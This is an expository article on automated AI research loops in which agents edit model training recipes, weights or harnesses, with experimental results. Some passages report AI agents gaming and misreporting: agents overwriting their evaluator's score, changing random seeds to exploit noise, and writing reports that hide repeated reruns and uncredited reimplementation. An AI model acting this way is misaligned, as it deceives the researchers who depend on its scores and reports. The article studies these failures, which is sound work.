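# Automated AI research loops that change both a model and its scaffolding

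## What a research loop is and what it can change

In an automated AI research loop, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to an AI system, runs the changed system, scores it, and keeps or discards the change according to the score. Engineers have long done this by hand when they tune a model or debug the software around it, and language models now write code well enough to do much of it. Some loops change a model's training data or training method, and so change its weights. Others change only the program around the model. Since 2026 a few have changed both.

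AI companies use agents in this way on their own systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute worries that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards. Academic work has grown quickly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that take part in their own improvement. When the survey came out in July 2026, 74 percent of the papers were from that year, though the search favoured recent work.

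A small invented example shows most of what matters about a research loop. Suppose a firm uses a language model to read scanned invoices and report the amount due. One file holds the model's instructions and a few lines of code that turn its reply into a number. The firm has recorded the correct amounts for fifty old invoices, and a test script runs all fifty and counts the matches. At first there are 31. An agent (a language model that can open files and run commands as well as write text) reads the log of the nineteen failures and finds that the code turns "1.240,00", a German supplier's way of writing 1,240, into 1.24. The agent edits the code, the script runs again, and the count rises to 36, so the edit stays. Next the agent adds an instruction to check every total twice. The count drops to 33, so the agent restores the old file and tries something else.

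A research loop needs only to edit the current version c, score the edited version c′, and keep the edit if it raises the score s. If s(c′) > s(c), the loop replaces c with c′. Otherwise, it keeps c.

### The parts of a loop

The editor is the model that proposes changes, and the solver is the model that does the scored task. In the invoice case, the agent is the editor and the invoice reader is the solver. One model can do both jobs, or a large, expensive model can be the editor for a small, cheap solver.

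The evaluator is whatever gives a candidate its score. Here it is a script with fifty known answers; elsewhere it may be a proof checker, a second language model that acts as a judge, or a person with a marking scheme. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because, inside a loop, "better" means only "scored higher by this evaluator". They attribute every failure they describe to this dependence.

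The invoice loop keeps one version at a time. Many research systems instead keep an archive of past candidates, with their scores and traces (a trace is the full log of a run: prompts, replies, tool calls and results). An edit that lowers the score now may be a necessary step towards a larger gain later, and a loop that keeps only its current best version discards it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agent code, keeps alternative versions as possible ancestors for this reason. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a useful line of descent need not improve at every generation.

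The last part of the loop is the budget, a limit on trials, hours or money. Without it, a comparison between two loops means little, because more trials will usually produce a better best result whatever the quality of the editor. Counting trials is not enough either, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two loops that test the same number of candidates may use very different amounts of resources to produce and check them.

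A round of the loop follows a fairly standard order. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides it into diagnosing the bottleneck, proposing changes, evaluating them and integrating the winner. Liu and colleagues call the whole mechanism that does these jobs the "improver", which includes more than the editor. In the invoice case, it includes the agent, the test script and the rule for when to restore the old file. The agent can't edit the script or the rule.

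### Weights and harness

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair:

A<sub>t</sub> = (θ<sub>t</sub>, Σ<sub>t</sub>)

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Σ stands for everything around the model that turns it into an agent, which researchers call the scaffold or the harness. They split Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the code that decides what happens when). The pair excludes the running state of a task, such as the conversation so far, which disappears when the task ends. A model that does better because a user corrected it two messages ago has not improved in this sense, since the next user gets the same agent as before.

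Either the model or the harness can cause the invoice task to fail. If the harness passes the model only the first page of a two-page invoice, and the total is on the second, a more capable model won't help. The German decimal comma error was also a harness failure, because the model read the figure correctly and the code then corrupted it. Other failures lie in the model's weights. The model may be unable to read faint handwriting, or may keep reporting the subtotal however clearly the prompt asks for the amount due. A harness can sometimes work around these failures, for example by enlarging the image. Some failures can be fixed by changing either part. If the model adds up line items wrongly, the firm can train it to add correctly or give it a calculator.

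Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context, and weight changes as slower and more expensive but stable and general. A harness is text, so undoing an edit means restoring a file, whereas changing the weights requires a training run and can shift the model's behaviour on tasks the change wasn't meant to affect.

Updating θ makes the model better at choosing among the actions available to it, using the information it has, while updating Σ changes those actions and that information. For example, a new tool adds something the model can do, and a new memory system changes the information it receives. So when a loop changes both θ and Σ, a model trained in one harness may face a somewhat different problem in the next, and a harness that suits the current weights may suit later ones less well.

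*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that, for any fixed weights, quality has a ceiling that no harness within the model's reach can exceed. Unlimited improvement would then require changing the weights or the architecture too. This assumption is plausible but not based on measurement. The paper also warns that frozen weights don't prove a system will soon level off, because the range of programs it can build may still be growing.

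An editor does not type new weights in by hand. It changes the training recipe, which covers the architecture, the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the objective and the schedule, and a training run does the rest. Three terms recur in this work:

- Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples that suit some particular purpose.
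- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely.
- A low-rank adapter freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA the model adds to W.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for that matrix holds about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. A research loop needs to train many variants and discard most of them, and adapters are small enough to make this practical.

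A loop that changes only the model moves the pair (θ, Σ) to (θ′, Σ), and one that changes only the harness moves it to (θ, Σ′). To reach (θ′, Σ′), a system must be able to change both. *SIA* (2026) does this by editing its harness and then updating the model's weights.

### From menus of settings to free editing

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He offered no algorithm for this. An early attempt at one was EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980 that stored its own problem-solving rules as objects it could modify and test. EURISKO's evaluator was its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules, and Ren and colleagues report that the program's practical success depended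 heavily on this work.

Machine learning researchers automated a more modest task, which was choosing the many settings of a training run. These "hyperparameters" include the number of layers and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The simplest method tries random combinations, while Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. Neural architecture search extended the approach to the shape of the network. In a well-known version from 2017, a controller learned to propose architectures. All these methods choose from options that people defined in advance, so they can find surprising combinations but cannot add new options.

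Language models loosened that restriction, because they can propose programs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to write new versions of a short function, ran each one, and put the best back into the prompt as a basis for further attempts. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extended the method to larger bodies of code, and some of the algorithms it found were then used in the infrastructure that AI development runs on. The next step was to give an agent an ordinary code file and let it change any part of it.

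*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) questions whether this freedom helps, arguing that agents that only adjust numeric settings offer little beyond classical tools. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, using autoresearch, a public repository in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. They extracted 14 settings from the training script to make a fixed menu. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, at five minutes a trial, and they ran the whole experiment three times. The score was bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

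| Method | Search space | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | none | about 0.991 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | free code editing | 0.9814 |
| Agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | free code editing | 0.9770 |
| Best classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |

When the agent could only choose from the menu, it settled early on a narrow range of settings and did worse than random search. The same model did far better when it could edit the code. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the stronger Claude model fell short of the best classical method, but the gap is 0.0002 and the three runs varied by roughly ten times that, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Claude had access to the internal state of a classical optimiser and could override its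 proposals on 30 percent of trials.

This ranking comes from one small task and models from early 2026, so it may well not hold for current models. The finding that results depend on model quality will probably hold up better. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the free-editing agent stayed at 0.9910, about where it started, which suggests that an open-ended search space is useful only if the model is good enough to use it.

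### Three claims about improvement

People use "self-improvement" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI improves some system. People often mean no more than this when they talk about automated AI research. For example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automated AI research.

A stronger claim is that AI improves itself. Whether this is true depends on what counts as the "self", a question Salvaggio (2026) presses in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the firm's editor is a large commercial model and its solver is a small one on a local machine, the editor is unchanged after a hundred rounds. If one model plays both parts, edits to the invoice harness still don't change the editor, because it runs in its own harness. But if the loop fine-tunes the weights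 they share, it changes the editor too, for better or worse.

The strongest claim is recursive self-improvement, which means that an improvement makes a system better at producing its next one. The grading scale in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* marks this distinction between its third and fourth levels. At the third level, a system proposes, applies and checks changes to its own components, but the improvement mechanism stays fixed. At the fourth, the system can also rewrite that mechanism.

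The AI Security Institute notes, however, that people often use the name to mean full automation, with no human intervention. Neither meaning implies the other. A loop could run for a year without a person and never get better at finding improvements, and a person could still approve every step in a loop whose editor does get better. Good's argument depends on whether the ability to improve grows from one generation to the next.

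A rising score supports the weakest claim, and only by the evaluator's measure. If the loop keeps an edit only when the score goes up, the recorded score cannot fall, and it can rise by chance, just as the highest total so far rises when someone keeps rolling a handful of dice. After several hundred edits, the winning invoice reader may have won partly because it fits quirks of the fifty invoices used to score it. A careful study therefore also reports a held-out test, on tasks that the loop never uses to choose or train anything. Even a gain on that test shows only that the solver is better. Whether the system changed itself depends on its design, which anyone can check by looking at which files and weights the loop may alter.

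Testing the strongest claim, that a loop has become better at making improvements, requires giving the old and revised improvers the same starting system and budget and seeing which gets further. A high task score is not enough, because Liu and colleagues report that an agent's current score can diverge from how productive its descendants turn out to be. They describe two such experiments. MetaRSI-v1 revises the policies that govern its own data, harness and model updates. Its revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the unrevised one, and 26.2 points over five rounds, compared with 20.7. The gains per round shrank for both, and the study counted the resources used to revise the improver separately. AIDE² rewrites a research agent over successive rounds. Its experiment compared an agent it had discovered with its original improver. After three runs of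 50 steps each, the discovered agent ended at about 0.780 and the original improver at about 0.782.

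## Loops that change the model

In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) reduced a research loop to three files and one graphics processor. An agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the whole model, its optimiser and its training loop, but it may not change `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and contains the evaluator. The third file, `program.md`, gives the agent its instructions in plain English. The human edits only this file to get better research from the loop.

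A round has four steps:

1. The agent reads the training script and the record of earlier results, and picks an idea.
2. It edits the script and commits the edit to git, a version-control system that can restore any earlier state.
3. It runs the script, which trains a new model from scratch for five minutes and then measures how well that model predicts text outside its training data.
4. If the score has improved, the commit stays and the next round starts from it. If not, the agent resets the script to the previous commit.

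The instructions in a fork (modified copy) of *autoresearch* for Apple computers have the agent weigh improvements against code complexity in the last step. An improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth keeping if it adds twenty lines of ugly code, but definitely is if it comes from deleting code. The agent must also never stop to ask whether to continue, because the person may be asleep. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

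### Bits per byte and the five-minute limit

The score is validation bits per byte. *AutoScientists* (2026), which set a team of agents to work on the same task, gives the formula, which amounts to this:

bits per byte = −Σ ln p(t<sub>i</sub>) / (B × ln 2)

Here p(t<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, and B is the length of the test text in bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. A byte is eight bits, so a model that scores 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size.

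Language models read text in chunks called tokens, so average error per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and needs 9 bits to predict it, while another splits it into three tokens and needs 3 bits for each. The second model looks three times as good per token, but the two are equal per byte because both need 9 bits for the same 12 letters. Scoring per byte therefore lets the agent change the vocabulary without shifting the score merely because the tokens are longer or shorter.

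The time limit makes runs comparable in a similar way. If every run had the same number of training steps, a model twice as large would usually win but take about twice as much compute, and the agent could keep improving the score just by enlarging the model. In a fixed five minutes, a larger model completes fewer steps, so it wins only if its size makes up for the lost training. The score then measures how good a model this machine can train in five minutes. The drawback, as Karpathy acknowledges, is that people with different hardware can't compare their results. On Apple machines, according to the fork's instructions, a model with four layers typically beats one with eight because it completes more steps in the time.

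Many of the gains come from fitting more training into the window. In the *AutoScientists* run, nine agents tried 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours and found seven improvements, which took the score from 0.998 to 0.978. About half of the gain came from one edit that halved the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update). The model then processed about the same amount of text in total, but with twice as many updates.

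That edit may well not help in a longer run. Large batches tend to become more useful late in training, when each example gives less information about which way the weights should move, so the best batch size for a five-minute run is unlikely to be the best for a five-week run. The loop also rejects changes that would have helped later. A larger model may learn more slowly per minute but end up far better. A safeguard against training collapsing after ten days slows the run slightly and brings no benefit in five minutes. Methods that stop a model from memorising repeated data look useless if the run ends before any data repeats.

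*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 140 tasks in designing machine learning methods, guards against this problem when it shrinks a task to an affordable size. It accepts the smaller version only if that version ranks the known methods in their published order. Autoresearch has no such check, so the only way to find out whether its discoveries hold at scale is to train a larger model. Karpathy did this. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. That model was still small, so the result is evidence for one step up in size and only weak evidence about the models that companies sell.

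### What agents choose to edit

An agent that is free to edit anything can still spend most of its time adjusting the learning rate. Matteo Saponati's *research loops and self-improvement* (2026) compared three OpenAI coding agents in a loop modelled on autoresearch. Each agent had ten runs of a little over four hours, as did a baseline that changed a setting at random at every step. GPT-5.3-codex mostly tuned the learning rate and did worse than the random baseline. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex-spark, a lighter and faster variant, also proposed changes to the architecture, and both beat the baseline. The most valuable idea in the experiment was making the model deeper, which Spark rarely proposed but gained a lot from.

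The share of an agent's edits that were accepted was a poor predictor of its final score, since an agent can make many tiny improvements without ever trying a large one. Saponati then replaced the evaluator with one that always returned the same number. All three agents explored more widely, making more changes to architecture and speed, apparently because small adjustments no longer improved the score. Two of them also ended up overwriting the score. When the evaluator returned random numbers around a fixed value, GPT-5.5 began changing the random seed, which gives the model different starting weights but doesn't improve the recipe.

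This was a one-person project with models from the spring of 2026, so the ranking of the three agents matters little now. The drift towards familiar settings is more interesting, because it also appeared when Ferreira and colleagues let an agent choose only from a list of options.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) assigned parts of the training recipe to different agents. On three tasks with fixed compute budgets, the agents improved the starting recipes by 0.81, 4.59 and 38.7 percent, though these figures can't be compared because each task uses a different measure. The largest gain came on a small language model, where the agents used a property of the hardware to process more text in the same time, then made a small refinement to the model's output layer. The paper concludes that such loops work when the agent does not control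 the metric, each trial uses limited resources, and results arrive soon enough to influence the next proposal.

### Wider searches

AI-written code was speeding up the training of commercial models before autoresearch existed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication used in training its Gemini models. The routine ran 23 percent faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. This kind of improvement is easy to trust because a faster routine that gives the same matrix product doesn't change the model's quality. Changes to architecture, data or learning algorithms do affect quality, and researchers have to train a model to find out by how much.

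*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) addresses all three. The system starts from notes on the research literature so that it doesn't repeat well-known mistakes. In each round, one agent reads some of these notes and a sample of earlier attempts, then writes a new program. Another part of the system runs the program, and an analyser condenses the logs into a short report for later rounds.

The architecture search started from DeltaNet, whose compute grows in proportion to text length, while the standard design's grows with the square of the length. Training a full-size model for every candidate was impractical, so the search trained candidates at about 20 million parameters, promising ones again at 340 million, and five finalists at 1.3 billion. Over 1,773 rounds, it found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet at 340 million parameters. The best finalist beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97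 points across all the benchmarks, nearly three times the margin of Mamba2, a strong human design.

Most of that margin comes from benchmarks that the search itself had used for scoring:

| Architecture | Designed by | Benchmarks used in the search | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | people | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Evolve | 57.28 | 44.99 |
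| HierGateNet | ASI-Evolve | 56.59 | 45.40 |

FusionGatedFIRNet, the overall winner, gained 1.52 points on the familiar benchmarks and 0.25 on the unfamiliar ones. HierGateNet gained 0.66 on the unfamiliar ones, so some improvement seems to transfer, but less than the headline result suggests. Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from, and class 10.1 percent of all candidates as novel but only 6.6 percent of the 105 successful ones. The rest built on the literature or on the system's own earlier trials.

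The data search produced a larger effect with much simpler ideas. The system wrote cleaning instructions for a 672-billion-token web corpus, tried each set on 500 documents, and had a model grade 50 before-and-after pairs from 1 to 10. No candidate needed a training run, so this search took far less compute than the architecture search. The strategies converged on removing web-page debris and duplicates, tidying the formatting, and protecting specialist content from deletion. Xu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on the raw and the cleaned corpus. The cleaned corpus gave an average score of 44.13 over 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the raw corpus and 42.42 for the best existing corpus in the comparison. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing yields 25 percent, rose from 27.5 to 46.1, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of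 everyday common sense, fell by about three points.

In the search for learning algorithms, the baseline was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's reward r<sub>i</sub> with the average for the group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer. One of the evolved algorithms compares answers in pairs instead, and averages the squashed differences:

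A<sub>i</sub> = average over j ≠ i of tanh(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>)

If one answer out of eight is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of about 2.6. With one right answer out of four, the advantage is about 1.7. The pairwise rule gives 0.76 in both cases, so a single lucky success on a hard problem can't dominate the update. The same algorithm also ignores a random part of the training signal from the most influential tokens, to stop the model from fixing on particular keywords.

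After 300 rounds, ten algorithms beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three of them also beat it in every tested domain on a 14-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the best algorithm scored 31.67 percent, compared with 20 percent for GRPO. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of three and a half problems. On OlympiadBench, which is larger and a better guide, the scores were 50.96 and 45.92.

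### Editing weights without training

In all these loops, the editor changes a recipe and a training run sets the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) left out the training run in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, and they call their method self-rewriting. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite a copy of its weights. The model could run the edited copy a limited number of times to check whether an edit had helped. The session blocked gradients (the derivatives that training algorithms follow) and optimisers, so every new value came from code the model wrote.

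The model had a conspicuous fault, which was that it often failed to stop. In one session, 80.5 percent of its practice answers ran into a limit of 4,096 tokens, yet 96 percent of the answers that it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, on answers that finished and answers that ran out of space. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. After several failed edits to late layers, it changed two matrices in layer 8:

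W ← W − 0.05 uu<sup>T</sup>W

The term uu<sup>T</sup>W is the part of the matrix's output that points along u, so the edit reduces the layer's contribution in the "not finishing" direction by 5 percent. On 490 held-out problems, now with a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

A revised procedure did better. The framework tested each finished edit once on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three, two of which produced significant gains, of 4.0 and 6.6 points. The larger gain came from adding 0.5 to the parameter that controls how quickly memory fades in each linear-attention layer.

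The 6.6-point gain is very unlikely to be chance, since the model answered each of the 490 problems eight times, but it came from the best of eight sessions, and most sessions changed nothing. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so the model probably got better at finishing its answers, and perhaps no better at mathematics. Fan and colleagues show the accuracy of "the model in use" rising over the eight sessions, but the gains do not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each newly submitted edit replaced the previous one.

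Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model could also partly repair deliberate damage. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything, and told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model found a matrix whose largest weight was 1,397 times the median and clipped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's score to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Clipping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0 percent. A planted fault with a single cause is much easier to find and fix than whatever limits a healthy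 model.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

Two studies from the second half of 2026 compare agents with human researchers, and their results appear to conflict. One, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could correct bad behaviour through post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training and shapes how it behaves. It covered ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, made-up claims, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

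For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and posted the score to a shared forum. The agent had to finalize the paper before any results came in, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

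The score for a benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score<sub>b</sub> − baseline<sub>b</sub>) / (1 − baseline<sub>b</sub>)

A model that resisted 60 percent of disguised harmful requests before training and 80 percent afterwards would score 0.5. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of the scores, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. A method also had to leave general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following largely intact.

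On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used scores on that hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another model tries to provoke it in conversation. Agents that optimised a single benchmark found nothing that generalised, so the variety of the tests seems to have mattered a good deal.

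The methods were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98 percent of proposals trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents usually settled on the approach that dominated the literature and then refined it. In two extra runs, they could proceed only with ideas that a judge model rated as novel. Benchmark scores in these runs were as good or better, but in the audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

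For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

This comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it reflects luck as well as skill. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that it is not a direct comparison. I put more weight on a second experiment, if only because both sides had the same chance to iterate. In that experiment, 30 agent runs started from a human idea and 30 from a direction the agents chose themselves, and the human ideas showed no advantage.

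 The same comparison also suggests that choosing a direction was not the hard part of this task.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same kind of audit, so the 65 percent probably overstates how aligned the model was.

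### An attempt at invention

In October, the research group Epoch AI set a harder task called InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can develop a training technique as good as one that people recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method that would beat a strong baseline. Neither had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

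Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique, on a generous reading, achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to.

Both agents' reports made the results seem better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen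 and Bye point out that a person would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automating the research.

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

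### Why both results can hold

The alignment agents worked on problems that already had several kinds of fix in the literature. They had to find a good version of one of them, and they could see from the benchmarks within the hour whether they were getting closer. InnovationEval also had a numerical score, but its baseline was already strong, and the known methods that Sol fell back on closed little of the remaining gap. The agents did well on the alignment task and badly on InnovationEval, as we would expect if they are good at refining familiar methods.

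A shortage of computing doesn't explain the difference. About 150 half-hour training runs for each alignment failure add up to 75 GPU-hours, and each agent in InnovationEval had 40 times that, although Epoch's individual experiments may well have used more computing.

The human baselines were also very different. SDPO is a finished method that its inventors could test and revise, and Epoch chose it because it works. The alignment agents competed with untested proposals from a single working day. If those 28 researchers had each submitted one untested idea for InnovationEval, most of the ideas would probably have fallen well short of SDPO too. InnovationEval so far covers only one paper, so it is unknown how typical its 15 percent result is.

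A lack of new ideas can't be the whole explanation either, because the models that knew about SDPO still failed to match it. Getting a described method to work takes many small decisions about settings and code. An early failure may mean the idea is bad or only that the implementation is, and Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work.

MLS-Bench supports the distinction between refining and inventing. Its tasks fix the general training settings, limit model size, and require a method to work in at least three different settings, so an agent can't succeed by tuning alone. Lyu and colleagues found that agents were still far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and that more search, compute or background material did not solve the problem. However, they tested models from the first half of 2026, and at least one related skill has improved quickly since then.

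*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments. A model is given a fixed research problem, plans experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing, though with only eight tasks the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37. Measured by computing used, frontier models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final score, the same models show no such acceleration, and the doubling time is 14.6 months.

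## Loops that rewrite the harness around a fixed model

A loop that edits only the harness needs no training run, so it can work on a commercial model whose weights no outsider can change. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe such a loop with very few built-in rules. It starts from a few existing harnesses and runs each on a set of search tasks. Every harness gets its own directory on disk, which holds its source code, scores and traces. A round then has four steps:

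1. A coding agent searches the directories with ordinary command-line tools and reads whatever code and traces it selects.
2. It writes a few new harnesses, each a single Python file.
3. A script rejects any file that doesn't fit the required interface and runs the rest on the search tasks.
4. The script saves the code, scores and traces of each new harness in a new directory, where the agent can read them in the next round.

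In symbols, the loop looks for

H* = argmax<sub>H</sub> E[r(τ, x)]

where x is a task, τ is the trace that the fixed model produces when harness H runs it on x, and r is the reward for that trace. Accuracy often competes with cost, such as the amount of text the model has to read. The loop therefore returns every harness that no other harness beats on both, and only these go on to a held-out test. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

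The editor was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. *HERO* (2026) has since run the same loop on coding and database tasks, with GPT-5 as the editor.

### Why full traces help

An editor can learn from a score how often a harness failed, but not why. In the invoice example, an editor who sees only a score of 31 out of 50 can't tell that the code turned "1.240,00" into 1.24. A summary such as "often wrong on foreign invoices" might lead the editor to rewrite the prompt, which would fix nothing. The trace contains both the model's correct reply and the wrong number the code produced, so the editor can find the faulty line.

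Lee and colleagues tested this on text classification, where the solver sees labelled examples one at a time and then has to label new texts. They varied what the editor could read:

| Available to the editor | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With traces, even the median harness scored higher than the best harness from either of the other conditions. Summaries barely improved the median score. These scores come from the search tasks in a single domain, so the size of the advantage may differ elsewhere.

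The traces from one evaluation can also run to 10 million tokens, while the earlier methods in the paper's comparison gave their editors at most about 26,000. No model can read 10 million tokens at once, so the editor searches files instead of receiving everything in its prompt. In one run it read a median of 82 files per round, about 40 percent of them traces.

That run was on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for an agent. The editor's first two harnesses each fixed a plausible bug and also rewrote the prompt, and they solved five and six fewer tasks than the original. The editor compared them and blamed the new prompt's instruction to clean up, which apparently led the solver to delete files it still needed. With the old prompt restored, the harness with the bug fixes solved only one task fewer than the original. After three more failures, the editor left the control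 logic alone and added a snapshot of the machine (its files, programming languages and package managers) to the solver's first prompt, which produced the best harness of the run. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the editor could not have found the common factor in its first two failures from their scores alone.

On held-out classification tasks, the best harness averaged 48.6 percent, compared with 40.9 for ACE, the strongest hand-designed method, and used less than a quarter as much added text. It also beat ACE by 73.1 to 70.2 on nine data sets that the search had not used. On TerminalBench-2, with Opus 4.6 as the solver, the new harness scored 76.4 percent, compared with 74.7 for the hand-built one it started from. This result is weaker evidence because the difference is one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score.

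### Choosing which version to build on

Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing a parent, the earlier version that the next edit starts from. Several other systems have such a rule, and in these the same coding agent solves the tasks and edits its own code.

SICA, from Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always builds on the best version so far. It stores the older versions and can consult them, but it never branches from a weaker one. "Best" means the highest utility:

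U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

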